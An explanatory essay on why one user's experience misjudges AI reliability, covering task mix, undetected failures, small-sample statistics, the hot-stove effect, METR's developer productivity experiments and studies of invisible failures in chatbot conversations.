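# Why individual user experience systematically misjudges the reliability of AI systems

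## What one user's record of successes and failures can measure

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it does what its user needs, without failure, under stated conditions. Researchers and developers estimate it by giving the system a fixed set of tasks, grading the results and publishing the share that were correct. Users also have their own memories of what worked and what went wrong, along with accounts from friends, reviewers and strangers online. This evidence is sincere and easy to get, but it misleads people in distinct and consistent ways.

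Suppose two people use the same chatbot with the same settings in the same month. An office manager mostly has it reword emails and reports a bad answer about one time in twenty. A local historian mostly asks it for dates, names and sources, and reports a bad answer about one time in five. Both can be right. As Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, two people running exactly the same program can face different probabilities of failure because one enters inputs that trigger a fault much more often than the other. Disagreements of this kind have become public. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) describes power users who run AI agents around the clock, and doubters who still see glitchy chatbots and viral mistakes.

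### Failures, rates and task mixes

A *failure* here is an output or action that does not do what the user needed, whether or not the user notices. The same output can therefore fail one person and serve another, as when an approximate date is good enough for a pub quiz but not for a footnote. A user's *own failure rate* is the share of that user's requests that fail, given that user's tasks and way of asking. A *published average* is a reported failure or success rate for a test set or a whole population of users.

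The idea that a program's failure rate depends on how it is used is much older than chatbots. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the standard American definition of software reliability, the probability that software runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) cites work from 1989 on testing a program the way its eventual users would use it. Engineers call that pattern of use the operational profile. Here, the plainer term *task mix* means the proportions of different kinds of task in a person's use or in a test.

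An old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, which Zhao recounts, shows how much the mix matters. About a third of the faults Adams examined each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. For the same reason, a long list of an AI system's known blunders is a poor guide to its reliability, because each blunder adds to a user's failure rate only when that user's requests trigger it.

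A language model's accuracy can differ widely between tasks that sound alike. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's reading tasks resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, the model would fail about 13% of them. If the proportions were reversed, the same model would fail about 41%. The mix of tasks also changes over time. Anthropic (2026), in its June report on how people use its Claude models, found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

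Failure rates also differ between people who give an AI the same task. In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Within the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about 3 points. Practice may explain some of this gap, and survivorship may explain some, because people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data.

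A user's record contains only the failures that the user notices. The *detection rate* is the share of failures that the user notices, and the *noticed failure rate* is the share of the user's requests that fail and that the user recognises as failures. Engineers use the term *oracle* for the procedure that decides whether an output failed. In everyday use the oracle is the user, who misses many failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, found no overt sign of a problem from the user in 79% of the failed conversations they studied.

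People are also in a poor position to estimate what share of failures they notice. The study *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 365 ratings of ways in which delegating work to an AI agent can go wrong. Participants who had experienced a given kind of failure rated it as more noticeable than participants who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for. The difference may also arise because people can't report failures they missed, so the experienced group includes only people who noticed at least one. The comparison does not separate these explanations, and if the second is even partly right, users' ratings will overstate how easy failures are to spot.

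### The formula

These quantities fit together in one line. Let t stand for a type of task, w(t) for its share of the user's requests, f(t) for the failure rate that this user meets on it, and d(t) for the share of those failures that the user notices. Then, summing over all task types:

noticed failure rate = Σ w(t) × f(t) × d(t)

Without d, the sum is the user's own failure rate, Σ w(t) × f(t). Zhao takes this usage-weighted failure probability from traditional software engineering, where the calculation assumes an accurate oracle. Including d removes that assumption.

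This example uses invented numbers for the office manager and the historian, and includes only two types of task. The AI system fails at the same rates for both users, 5% on emails and 30% on facts and sources. The historian has reference books to hand and catches most factual errors, while the office manager catches few. The last column of the table gives totals for both task types together.

| | Emails | Facts and sources | All requests |
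|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager: task mix | 80% | 20% | |
| Office manager: detection rate | 90% | 20% | |
| Office manager: own failure rate | 4.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Office manager: noticed failure rate | 3.6% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Historian: task mix | 20% | 80% | |
| Historian: detection rate | 90% | 80% | |
| Historian: own failure rate | 1.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Historian: noticed failure rate | 0.9% | 19.2% | 20.1% |

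Each entry in the four rows of rates is a share of all that user's requests, so the office manager's 4.0% is 80% of 5%. The chatbot fails the office manager twice as often as the office manager thinks. Most of those failures occur in the fifth of requests that concern facts, where the office manager misses four in five of the failures. The historian's impression is much more accurate. The two users' reports differ by a factor of about four, while the underlying rates differ by a factor of two and a half, so differences in detection have exaggerated a real difference in experience.

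A user's memory reflects only the product of the three factors. A user who notices failures on 5% of requests can't tell from that record alone whether the system failed on 5% of requests and they noticed every failure, or it failed on 25% and they noticed one in five.

A published average also depends on the mix of tasks, the failure rate for each task, and the share of failures detected. The test sets the mix, and the failure rates come from other people's requests or from the test-writer's wording. The detection rate is close to 1 because somebody checks each answer against a key. Suppose a test of the same chatbot splits its questions evenly between emails and facts, and its carefully worded requests fail 4% of the time for emails and 24% for facts. The published average is then 14%, which is too high for the office manager and too low for the historian. In *The Anthropic Economic Index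 report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) put Claude's success rate at 67% over about a million conversations from November 2025, but the rate was 61% for software development and 78% for managing everyday personal life.

Even a published average may not detect failures reliably. Claude itself judged whether those conversations succeeded. Answer keys also contain errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The paper also argues that a success rate cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often, so it measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately.

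A test uses the same mix of questions, w, for every model, but in a person's life w depends on the model, because people ask a model the questions they expect it to answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) draw this contrast in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* and prove that it can reverse the ranking of two models. A model that can answer every question its rival can, and more, may still do worse in use if its successes lead people to ask it questions it cannot answer.

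Real users can see very different failure rates. Potts and Sudhof, the pair who counted invisible failures, analysed about 21,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 in a second paper, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026). They had language models grade each conversation for signs of failure and for the user's skill. Failures turned up in 24% of the least skilled users' conversations and 64% of the most skilled users'. Of these failures, 12% were plainly visible in the first group and 59% in the second, so users would notice a failure in roughly 3% and 38% of conversations respectively. Judging by the failures they noticed, the least skilled users would therefore consider the product much more reliable than the most skilled users would.

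All three factors contribute to that gap. Skilled users brought harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5. When Potts and Sudhof held complexity and conversation length constant, skill was associated with more success, so the relationship between skill and f is the reverse of the one in the raw totals. The multiplication is rough. A failure counts as "visible" only if the user gave some overt sign of it in the text, which excludes cases where someone notices a mistake and leaves without comment. The grading also relied partly on users' reactions, so it may have missed failures among people who never react. The models are now old and the levels will have changed, but the reasons for the gap still apply to newer models.

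### Random error and systematic error

The office manager's 4.8% is a long-run figure, and chance will move the count up or down in any given month. This random error shrinks as requests accumulate. For a noticed failure rate p and n independent requests, its typical size is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2 percentage points after 100 requests and 0.2 after 10,000. (Requests that share a conversation or a document are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent requests.) The gap between the 4.8% of requests that the office manager notices failing and the 10% that actually fail is a systematic error. It pushes the figure in the same direction every time, so a longer record only makes the wrong figure more precise. Zhao gives the same warning in engineering terms, that more observations do not correct an unrepresentative profile of use or a biased judge.

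In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey that recruited through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The estimate from a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points. The researchers calculated that the Facebook survey in April was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

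In their equation, a survey's error equals the correlation between responding and being vaccinated, times √((N − n)/n), times the standard deviation of the answer in the population, where N is the size of the population and n is the number of respondents. With some 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the middle term is about 32, and the standard deviation is about 0.5. A correlation of only about 0.01 is then enough to produce an error of 17 points.

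A heavy user's record resembles the Facebook survey more than the panel. Its thousands of requests all reflect one person's habits, and the same person judged every result. Ten thousand requests justify confidence about the noticed failure rate but none about the detection rate.

Whether the habits matter depends on the question. If the historian wants to know how often the chatbot will fail at the work they already give it, w and f are right by construction, an advantage no published average has. The remaining sources of error are missed failures and changes to the system. If the question is how the chatbot would do with contracts, or whether a colleague should rely on it, w and f are also wrong.

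People sometimes reject a correct answer. The formula also omits these cases, because it counts only real failures that the user recognises. Zhao notes that an oracle can make this mistake too. A user who often makes it may remember more failures than there were.

### From a record to a belief

To get from a record to an opinion about reliability, users also generalise from it and add what other people report, and either step can introduce new errors. Nobody can try every question, so people see how a system handles a few and infer how it would handle others. Vafa and colleagues point out that when those inferences do not match what the model can do, users end up overconfident or underconfident. Other people's reports depend on which tasks those people tried and how often they noticed errors, and people are more likely to share some experiences than others.

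As a result, users may trust a chatbot too much or too little. The office manager, pleased with the emails, may ask it a question about employment law and trust the reply. The historian may advise a friend against using it for emails, though it fails at only one in twenty. According to Axios, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, thinks many people base their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Karpathy reports spending 16 hours a day directing swarms of AI agents, which gives him a very large sample, but of one unusual mix of tasks.

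## Small samples, rare failures and self-chosen tasks

Chance alone can mislead a careful, honest user about a chatbot's reliability. Suppose each request has an independent 1% chance of failing, and users notice every failure. After 50 requests each, no user will have observed a failure rate of exactly 1%. About 60% of users will have seen no failures, about 31% will have seen one (a rate of 2%), and the remaining 9% will have seen two or more (at least 4%).

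These shares come from the binomial distribution. If each request fails with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures in n requests is the number of ways to pick k requests out of n, times p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). For k = 0 this is (1 − p)^n, which is about 0.605 when p = 0.01 and n = 50.

Pooling all these records would give the correct average failure rate, 1%. But most users' records show a rate below that, and an unlucky minority's show a rate of 2% or more. Someone who has never had a problem and someone who has had three may each think the other careless, when the only difference between them is luck. The table gives the share of users who would see no failures.

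| Failure rate | After 10 requests | After 50 requests | After 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 74.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

Ten requests are enough for most people to discover that a system is very bad, but they rarely show whether a system fails once in a hundred requests or once in a thousand. That difference is trivial for party invitations but serious for drug doses, where a failure can do much more harm.

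Comparing two systems is even harder. Suppose a user sends 50 requests to each of two chatbots, one that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 3%. The better chatbot will have fewer failures in only about 62% of such trials. The two will tie in about 26%, and the worse one will have fewer failures in about 12%. So even after a hundred requests, a user can easily miss a threefold difference in failure rates or get it backwards.

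### The rule of three

A user with a spotless record can still work out how bad the system might be. The probability of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians conventionally treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce a run this clean less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is then the one that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

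Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n independent uses without a failure, failure rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at 95% confidence.

If a user has seen no failures, the rule of three estimates the 95% upper limit on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of uses. For 50 uses the rule gives 6%, close to the exact 5.8%. For ten uses it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%. It takes about 300 uses without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one user in twenty would have had such a clean run. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit.

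A user who sees one failure in 50 uses still knows little about the true failure rate, which could be anywhere from about 0.05% to nearly 11% at 95% confidence.

The rule gives an upper limit only on the rate of failures the user notices. If the user notices a share d of failures, the upper limit on the AI's total failure rate on that user's tasks is about 3/(n × d). The office manager from the earlier example notices one in five of the chatbot's factual errors. If the manager asked 50 factual questions and saw no problems, the upper limit on the noticed failure rate would be 6%, but the chatbot's total failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 30%.

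### Why repeated requests count for less

The binomial figures and the rule of three both assume that requests are independent, but few people's are. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise the same kind of spreadsheet every Monday is mostly repeating one test. If the chatbot reads the layout correctly in the first week, it will probably do so in the fiftieth. The 50 summaries are good evidence of how reliably it handles that kind of spreadsheet, but weak evidence of how it handles spreadsheets in general.

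Suppose requests come in groups of m, such as ten questions about one document, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ. By a formula from survey statistics, n requests then provide about as much information about the overall failure rate as n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent ones. With 50 requests in five groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 50 requests are equivalent to about nine independent ones. If none of the 50 failed, failure rates of up to nearly 30% would still be plausible, compared with 6% if the requests were independent.

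Grouping can also make a system look far worse than it is. In the extreme case, the chatbot answers all ten questions about a document correctly unless it misreads the document, in which case it gets all ten wrong. If it misreads 1% of documents, about 95% of users who bring five documents will see no failures. The other 5% will see at least ten failures in 50 requests, a failure rate of 20% or more. The average over all users is still 1%, but almost everyone concludes that the chatbot never fails, while a few conclude that it is very unreliable.

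A heavy user's thousands of requests may involve only a handful of documents, one codebase and one way of asking. A new project can cause failures that none of those requests triggered.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are an extreme case, because the failures people care about most are very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark was American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

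The first calculation is the exact form of the rule of three. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles demonstrate that reliability with confidence C = 1 − R^n. For deaths, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without one, which is 3 divided by the death rate per mile. The second row of the table allows for failures and is for estimating the rate to within 20%. The third is for showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists.

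| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. They also noted that the task gets harder as the cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

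The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed, and only indirectly on the number of miles driven. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, estimating a rate to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence requires about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures. The same arithmetic applies roughly to a chatbot. To estimate a 1% failure rate that precisely, a user would have to make around 9,600 requests and recognise all 96 failures.

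When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, has since analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, over 200 times as many (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company found 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

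That mileage is more than enough to detect a difference in injuries. It exceeds the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for detecting a 20% improvement, and an 82% improvement is much easier to detect. For deaths alone, it falls just short of the 275 million miles needed even if no one had died, and far short of the billions needed to measure the rate. The comparison is approximate because Kalra and Paddock used national figures for all vehicles and roads, while Waymo compares its cars with drivers in similar conditions. Measuring ordinary crashes takes fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200.

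A passenger's own rides in self-driving cars provide almost no evidence about how safe the cars are. Someone who takes 200 five-mile rides has travelled 1,000 miles. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, about one such passenger in 1,300 would experience an injury. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, about one in 130 would. More than 99% of passengers would experience no injury in either case, and their confidence would come from smooth braking and sensible lane changes.

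Even 270 million miles have limits as evidence. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so the current system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. The total also combines different kinds of driving. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, so a count of injury crashes does not include them, however many miles it covers.

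### How people weigh rare events

The discussion so far has assumed that users keep an accurate record of results and are misled only by luck and repetition. Real people also give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Psychologists study this with simple gambles in which participants learn what each option pays by trying it.

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) gave some participants a written description of the odds. Others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the people who read the odds, but only 28% of those who sampled.

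Small samples explain much of that difference. The median participant pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Such a person misses the danger because their sample contains no sign of it, not because they misjudge the evidence.

Luck cannot be the whole explanation. Barron and Erev (2003) had people make a long series of choices, each of which counted, and again found that they acted as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ran a version with 110 people as a comparison for language models. Each person chose between two buttons 100 times and saw the results of both after every choice. In one task, the first button always gave 0 points. The second gave 1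 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the other 10%, for an average loss of 0.1 points per choice. People chose the second button 71% of the time.

The bias also led people to avoid a risky option that was slightly better on average. In a second task, the risky button lost 1 point nine times in ten and won 10 points otherwise, while the other button paid nothing. People chose the risky button only 28% of the time. In both tasks they favoured whichever option usually did better, although they would have seen the rare outcome about ten times in 100 rounds.

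An AI tool can have the same structure as the losing gamble. If it saves one minute on nine tasks out of ten but needs ten minutes of repairs on the tenth, its user loses a minute for every ten tasks. The user still has nine pleasant experiences for each bad one, and may well keep using it. Conversely, people may too quickly abandon a tool that is usually a slight nuisance but occasionally saves hours.

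The experiments measured choices rather than beliefs, so a participant might have known that the large loss came up one time in ten and still have enjoyed winning on the other nine. The mistake also lost participants only a tenth of a point per round on average. But the pattern appears in many experiments, and Horowitz and Plonsky describe it as one of the most robust in the field.

In their data, a surprise also seems to make people change what they are doing, even when it confirms that they were right. People who had just chosen the gamble switched to the safe button 22% of the time after the usual 1-point gain and 33% of the time after a 10-point loss. People who had just chosen the safe button also became more likely to switch, from 48% to 58%, when they saw that the gamble would have lost them 10 points. This second result complicates the simple idea that people overreact to whatever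 happened last, because these people were switching to the gamble.

The influence of a rare event on people's choices falls and then rises again. In both tasks, it was lowest three rounds after the event and then gradually recovered. In earlier research that Horowitz and Plonsky cite, it peaked around 12 to 15 rounds after the event. The researchers call this a wavy recency effect. If something similar happens with chatbots, a person's apparent trust after a serious mistake will depend on how long ago the mistake was, even if the person has learned nothing new about the system. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was using a chatbot.

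People who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare outcomes less weight than they deserve when making choices, whereas people who read a description of the odds tend to give them too much. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap. A user who has received 200 good answers may therefore worry too little about fabricated quotations, while someone who has only read a warning about them may worry too much.

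### The hot-stove effect

Horowitz and Plonsky's participants could see what the button they rejected would have paid. Someone who stops using a chatbot gets no such feedback, so a bad first impression can last indefinitely. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose a tool succeeds 80% of the time for everyone. Users quit if their first try fails and otherwise make ten tries in total. Each user then takes their own success rate as their estimate of the tool's reliability.

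- The 20% whose first try fails quit, believing that the tool succeeds 0% of the time.
- The other 80% have one success already and average 7.2 more from their next nine tries. Their average estimate is 8.2 out of 10, or 82%.
- The average belief over everyone is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 0%, which is about 66%.

The average is 14 points too low even though every user remembers correctly and the tool is equally reliable for everyone. Users who succeed on the first try keep going, and later tries dilute their early luck, but users who fail stop, so nothing corrects their error. One failure in one try is compatible with any failure rate from 2.5% to 100% at 95% confidence, so the users who quit acted on almost no information.

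Most of this bias disappears if everyone makes three tries before deciding whether to quit. If they quit only when at least two tries fail, about 10% quit instead of 20%, and the average belief rises to about 76%, 4 points below the true reliability.

People who still use the tool give too favourable a picture of it. In the example the excess is only 2 points, but it grows if users have different success rates. Suppose the tool succeeds 90% of the time on the tasks of half the users and 50% of the time on those of the other half, for an average of 70%. After the users whose first try failed have left, the average among those who remain is about 76%, because people with harder tasks were more likely to quit. A survey of current users would then overstate how well the tool works for a newcomer, while a survey of everyone who had ever tried it would find people too pessimistic on average. Public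 accounts are filtered further, because only some users post about their experience.

People can also give up on one kind of task but keep using the tool for others. A historian who gets two invented references in the first week may stop asking for references and keep asking for translations. The historian then notices failures less often, although the chatbot hasn't improved. If a later model does handle references well, the historian will be slow to find out. Because users choose tasks based on what they already believe about the tool, their experience tends to confirm those beliefs.

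The same process can produce overconfidence. Someone who has learned to ask only safe questions builds up a long record of success, and may later take it as evidence that the system is also reliable on the questions they stopped asking.

### Two experiments with software developers

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has run two experiments that compare people's impressions of AI with measurements. Both measured speed, not reliability, so their percentages are not failure rates. But both tested whether experienced people can judge a tool from their own use of it, and the second was affected by the kind of self-selection described above.

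For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

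Before the experiment, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They instead took 19% longer on tasks when they could use it. Afterward, they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts also predicted a cut, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers had a good idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. They were wrong only about the difference that AI made, which is hard to experience directly because a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

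Each developer also had a small sample of about 15 tasks, which were split between the two conditions and varied greatly in length. Even for all 246 tasks, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. One developer's share of the data would give an interval roughly four times as wide, far too wide to distinguish a slowdown of 19% from a speedup of 20%. The developers erred in the same direction, rather than at random, because they had started out optimistic and their own results were too noisy to change their minds.

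Other explanations are possible. Screen recordings showed that when the developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking output. Some said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may seem faster. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the lower effort contributed to the slowdown, but they did find evidence that unreliable output contributed. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

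The result covers only 16 developers, who used early-2025 tools on large, mature codebases they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising it and say that AI might well speed up work on new or unfamiliar code. One participant has similar reservations in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, but admits that, since the results came out, they are less confident in any sense they have of being faster.

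METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools that could program for long stretches on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

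The 57 developers who took part, ten of them from the first experiment, provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. They again chose which tasks to submit before each was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. In surveys, between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

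| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, and an invented example shows how withholding tasks could lower the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is about 17%. Random assignment doesn't correct for this because it makes the comparison fair only for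 the tasks that developers submit.

This argument depends on the developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. In the first experiment they badly misjudged AI's average benefit, and METR describes developers' reports of very large speedups as potentially quite unreliable. They may still know which tasks benefit most, even if they exaggerate how much AI helps. That seems likely when the difference is between two hours and 20, and less likely when it is between two hours and two and a half. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown. It gives more weight to its conversations with participants in concluding that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

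It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Others told METR that with AI they attempted different kinds of task or produced work of a different quality. Comparing hours spent on the same list of tasks misses both differences.

One remedy is to give every participant the same task, so that nobody can leave out an awkward one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But the pilot compared two AI models rather than AI with unaided work, and it used a single task, which may be unlike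 those a particular developer would choose.

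## Failures that users do not notice

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for code and facts. The code fails 8% of the time, and the user notices 80% of those failures because the program crashes or prints nonsense. The factual answers fail 20% of the time, but the user notices only 10% of those failures because a wrong date looks like a right one. The user therefore notices failures in 6.4% of the code and 2% of the factual answers. Code seems to fail about three times as often as facts, although the factual answers actually fail two and a half times as often as the code.

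This reversal happens whenever the detection rates of two tasks differ by a larger factor than their failure rates. Here the detection rates differ by a factor of 8 and the failure rates by a factor of 2.5.

A user who acts on this false impression will encounter more failures but notice fewer of them. If half the user's requests are for code and half for facts, the chatbot fails on 14% of requests and the user notices failures on 4.2%. If the user then asks for facts more often because the chatbot seems best at them, until they make up 80% of requests, it fails on 17.6% of requests but the user notices failures on only 2.9%.

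An update to the chatbot can mislead the user in the same way. If a new version got 25% of the facts wrong but phrased its errors so convincingly that the user noticed only 4% of them, the noticed failure rate would fall from 2% to 1%.

### Invisible failures in real conversations

Potts and Sudhof tried to count the failures that real users did not comment on. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations with identifying details removed.

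Of 100,000 English-language conversations, 63% contained a failure. In 79% of those conversations the user did not overtly react, and Potts and Sudhof call these failures "invisible". In another 12% the failure was visible, because the user corrected the AI, complained or repeated the request. The other 9% were mixed, with the user reacting to some problems but not others.

Language models graded the conversations in two stages. First, three models tagged each turn with any of 63 signals, such as a factual error by the AI or a correction by the user. Then Claude Opus 4.6 used a short report of the tags, without the conversation, to determine whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted.

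On a sample of 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of these judgements when both read the same report of tags. When they worked from the conversations alone, they agreed on 86%, and on only 75% when judging whether a conversation was an invisible failure. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the models shared a report. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Potts and Sudhof read samples of conversations while designing the method, but their agreement figures don't measure how often the models agree with people.

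They sorted the invisible failures into eight types. Three of these were each more common than all the visible failures put together:

- In a "walkaway", the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved and no complaint.
- In a "silent mismatch", the AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask.
- In a "confidence trap", the AI states something false with complete certainty, often with invented details and real-sounding sources, and the user accepts it.

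Rarer types include conversations that drift off topic, repeat themselves without progress, or contain contradictions that the AI never acknowledges. Only ten conversations fitted none of the specific types.

The mix of failures differed by subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often know enough to object. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, and confidence traps with factual knowledge. This fits the invented example of code and facts, but the statistic that Potts and Sudhof used can exaggerate small differences. The pattern was the same but weaker when they compared plain percentages.

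### Silence is not proof of deception

Users who leave without comment may still have noticed the failure. Of the three common types of failure, only the confidence trap implies that the user was fooled. Other users find the error later, when the code won't run or the library has no such book, and never return to the chat to report it.

Users' silence may also mean that nothing was wrong. The grading models checked for problems such as answering an ambiguous request without asking what the user meant. If the AI guessed correctly, the user got what they needed, and grading the answer as a failure is a mistake.

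In 63% of the conversations, the user's only message came before the answer, so it could not contain a reaction to that answer. Counting only conversations with more than one user message lowered the invisible share of failures from 79% to 50%.

The 50% figure is also biased, because the longer conversations contain too many users who object. A user who objects to the first answer has to send a second message, which moves the conversation into the longer group, while one who silently accepts the same answer stays in the shorter group. The figure therefore probably understates how often people let a failure pass.

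Neither figure gives the detection rate, and the data support only a rough minimum. Users reacted to at least one problem in 21% of the failed conversations, counting both visible and mixed failures. If the grading is right, users noticed something in at least that share of failed conversations. The true share could be much higher.

### Newer models

The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the same requests from 2,000 single-message conversations: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The share of conversations with a failure fell from 41.7% to under 10%.

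That is a large improvement, though the grader may have missed some failures. Opus 4.6 was far more capable than the models it graded in the original conversations. In the re-run, it graded its own answers and those of models much closer to it in ability, and a model may overlook mistakes it would make itself.

Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This is weak evidence about users, because no user saw the new answers. The "walkaway" remained one of the most common types, but in these exchanges the label can only reflect the grader's guess about what a user would have done.

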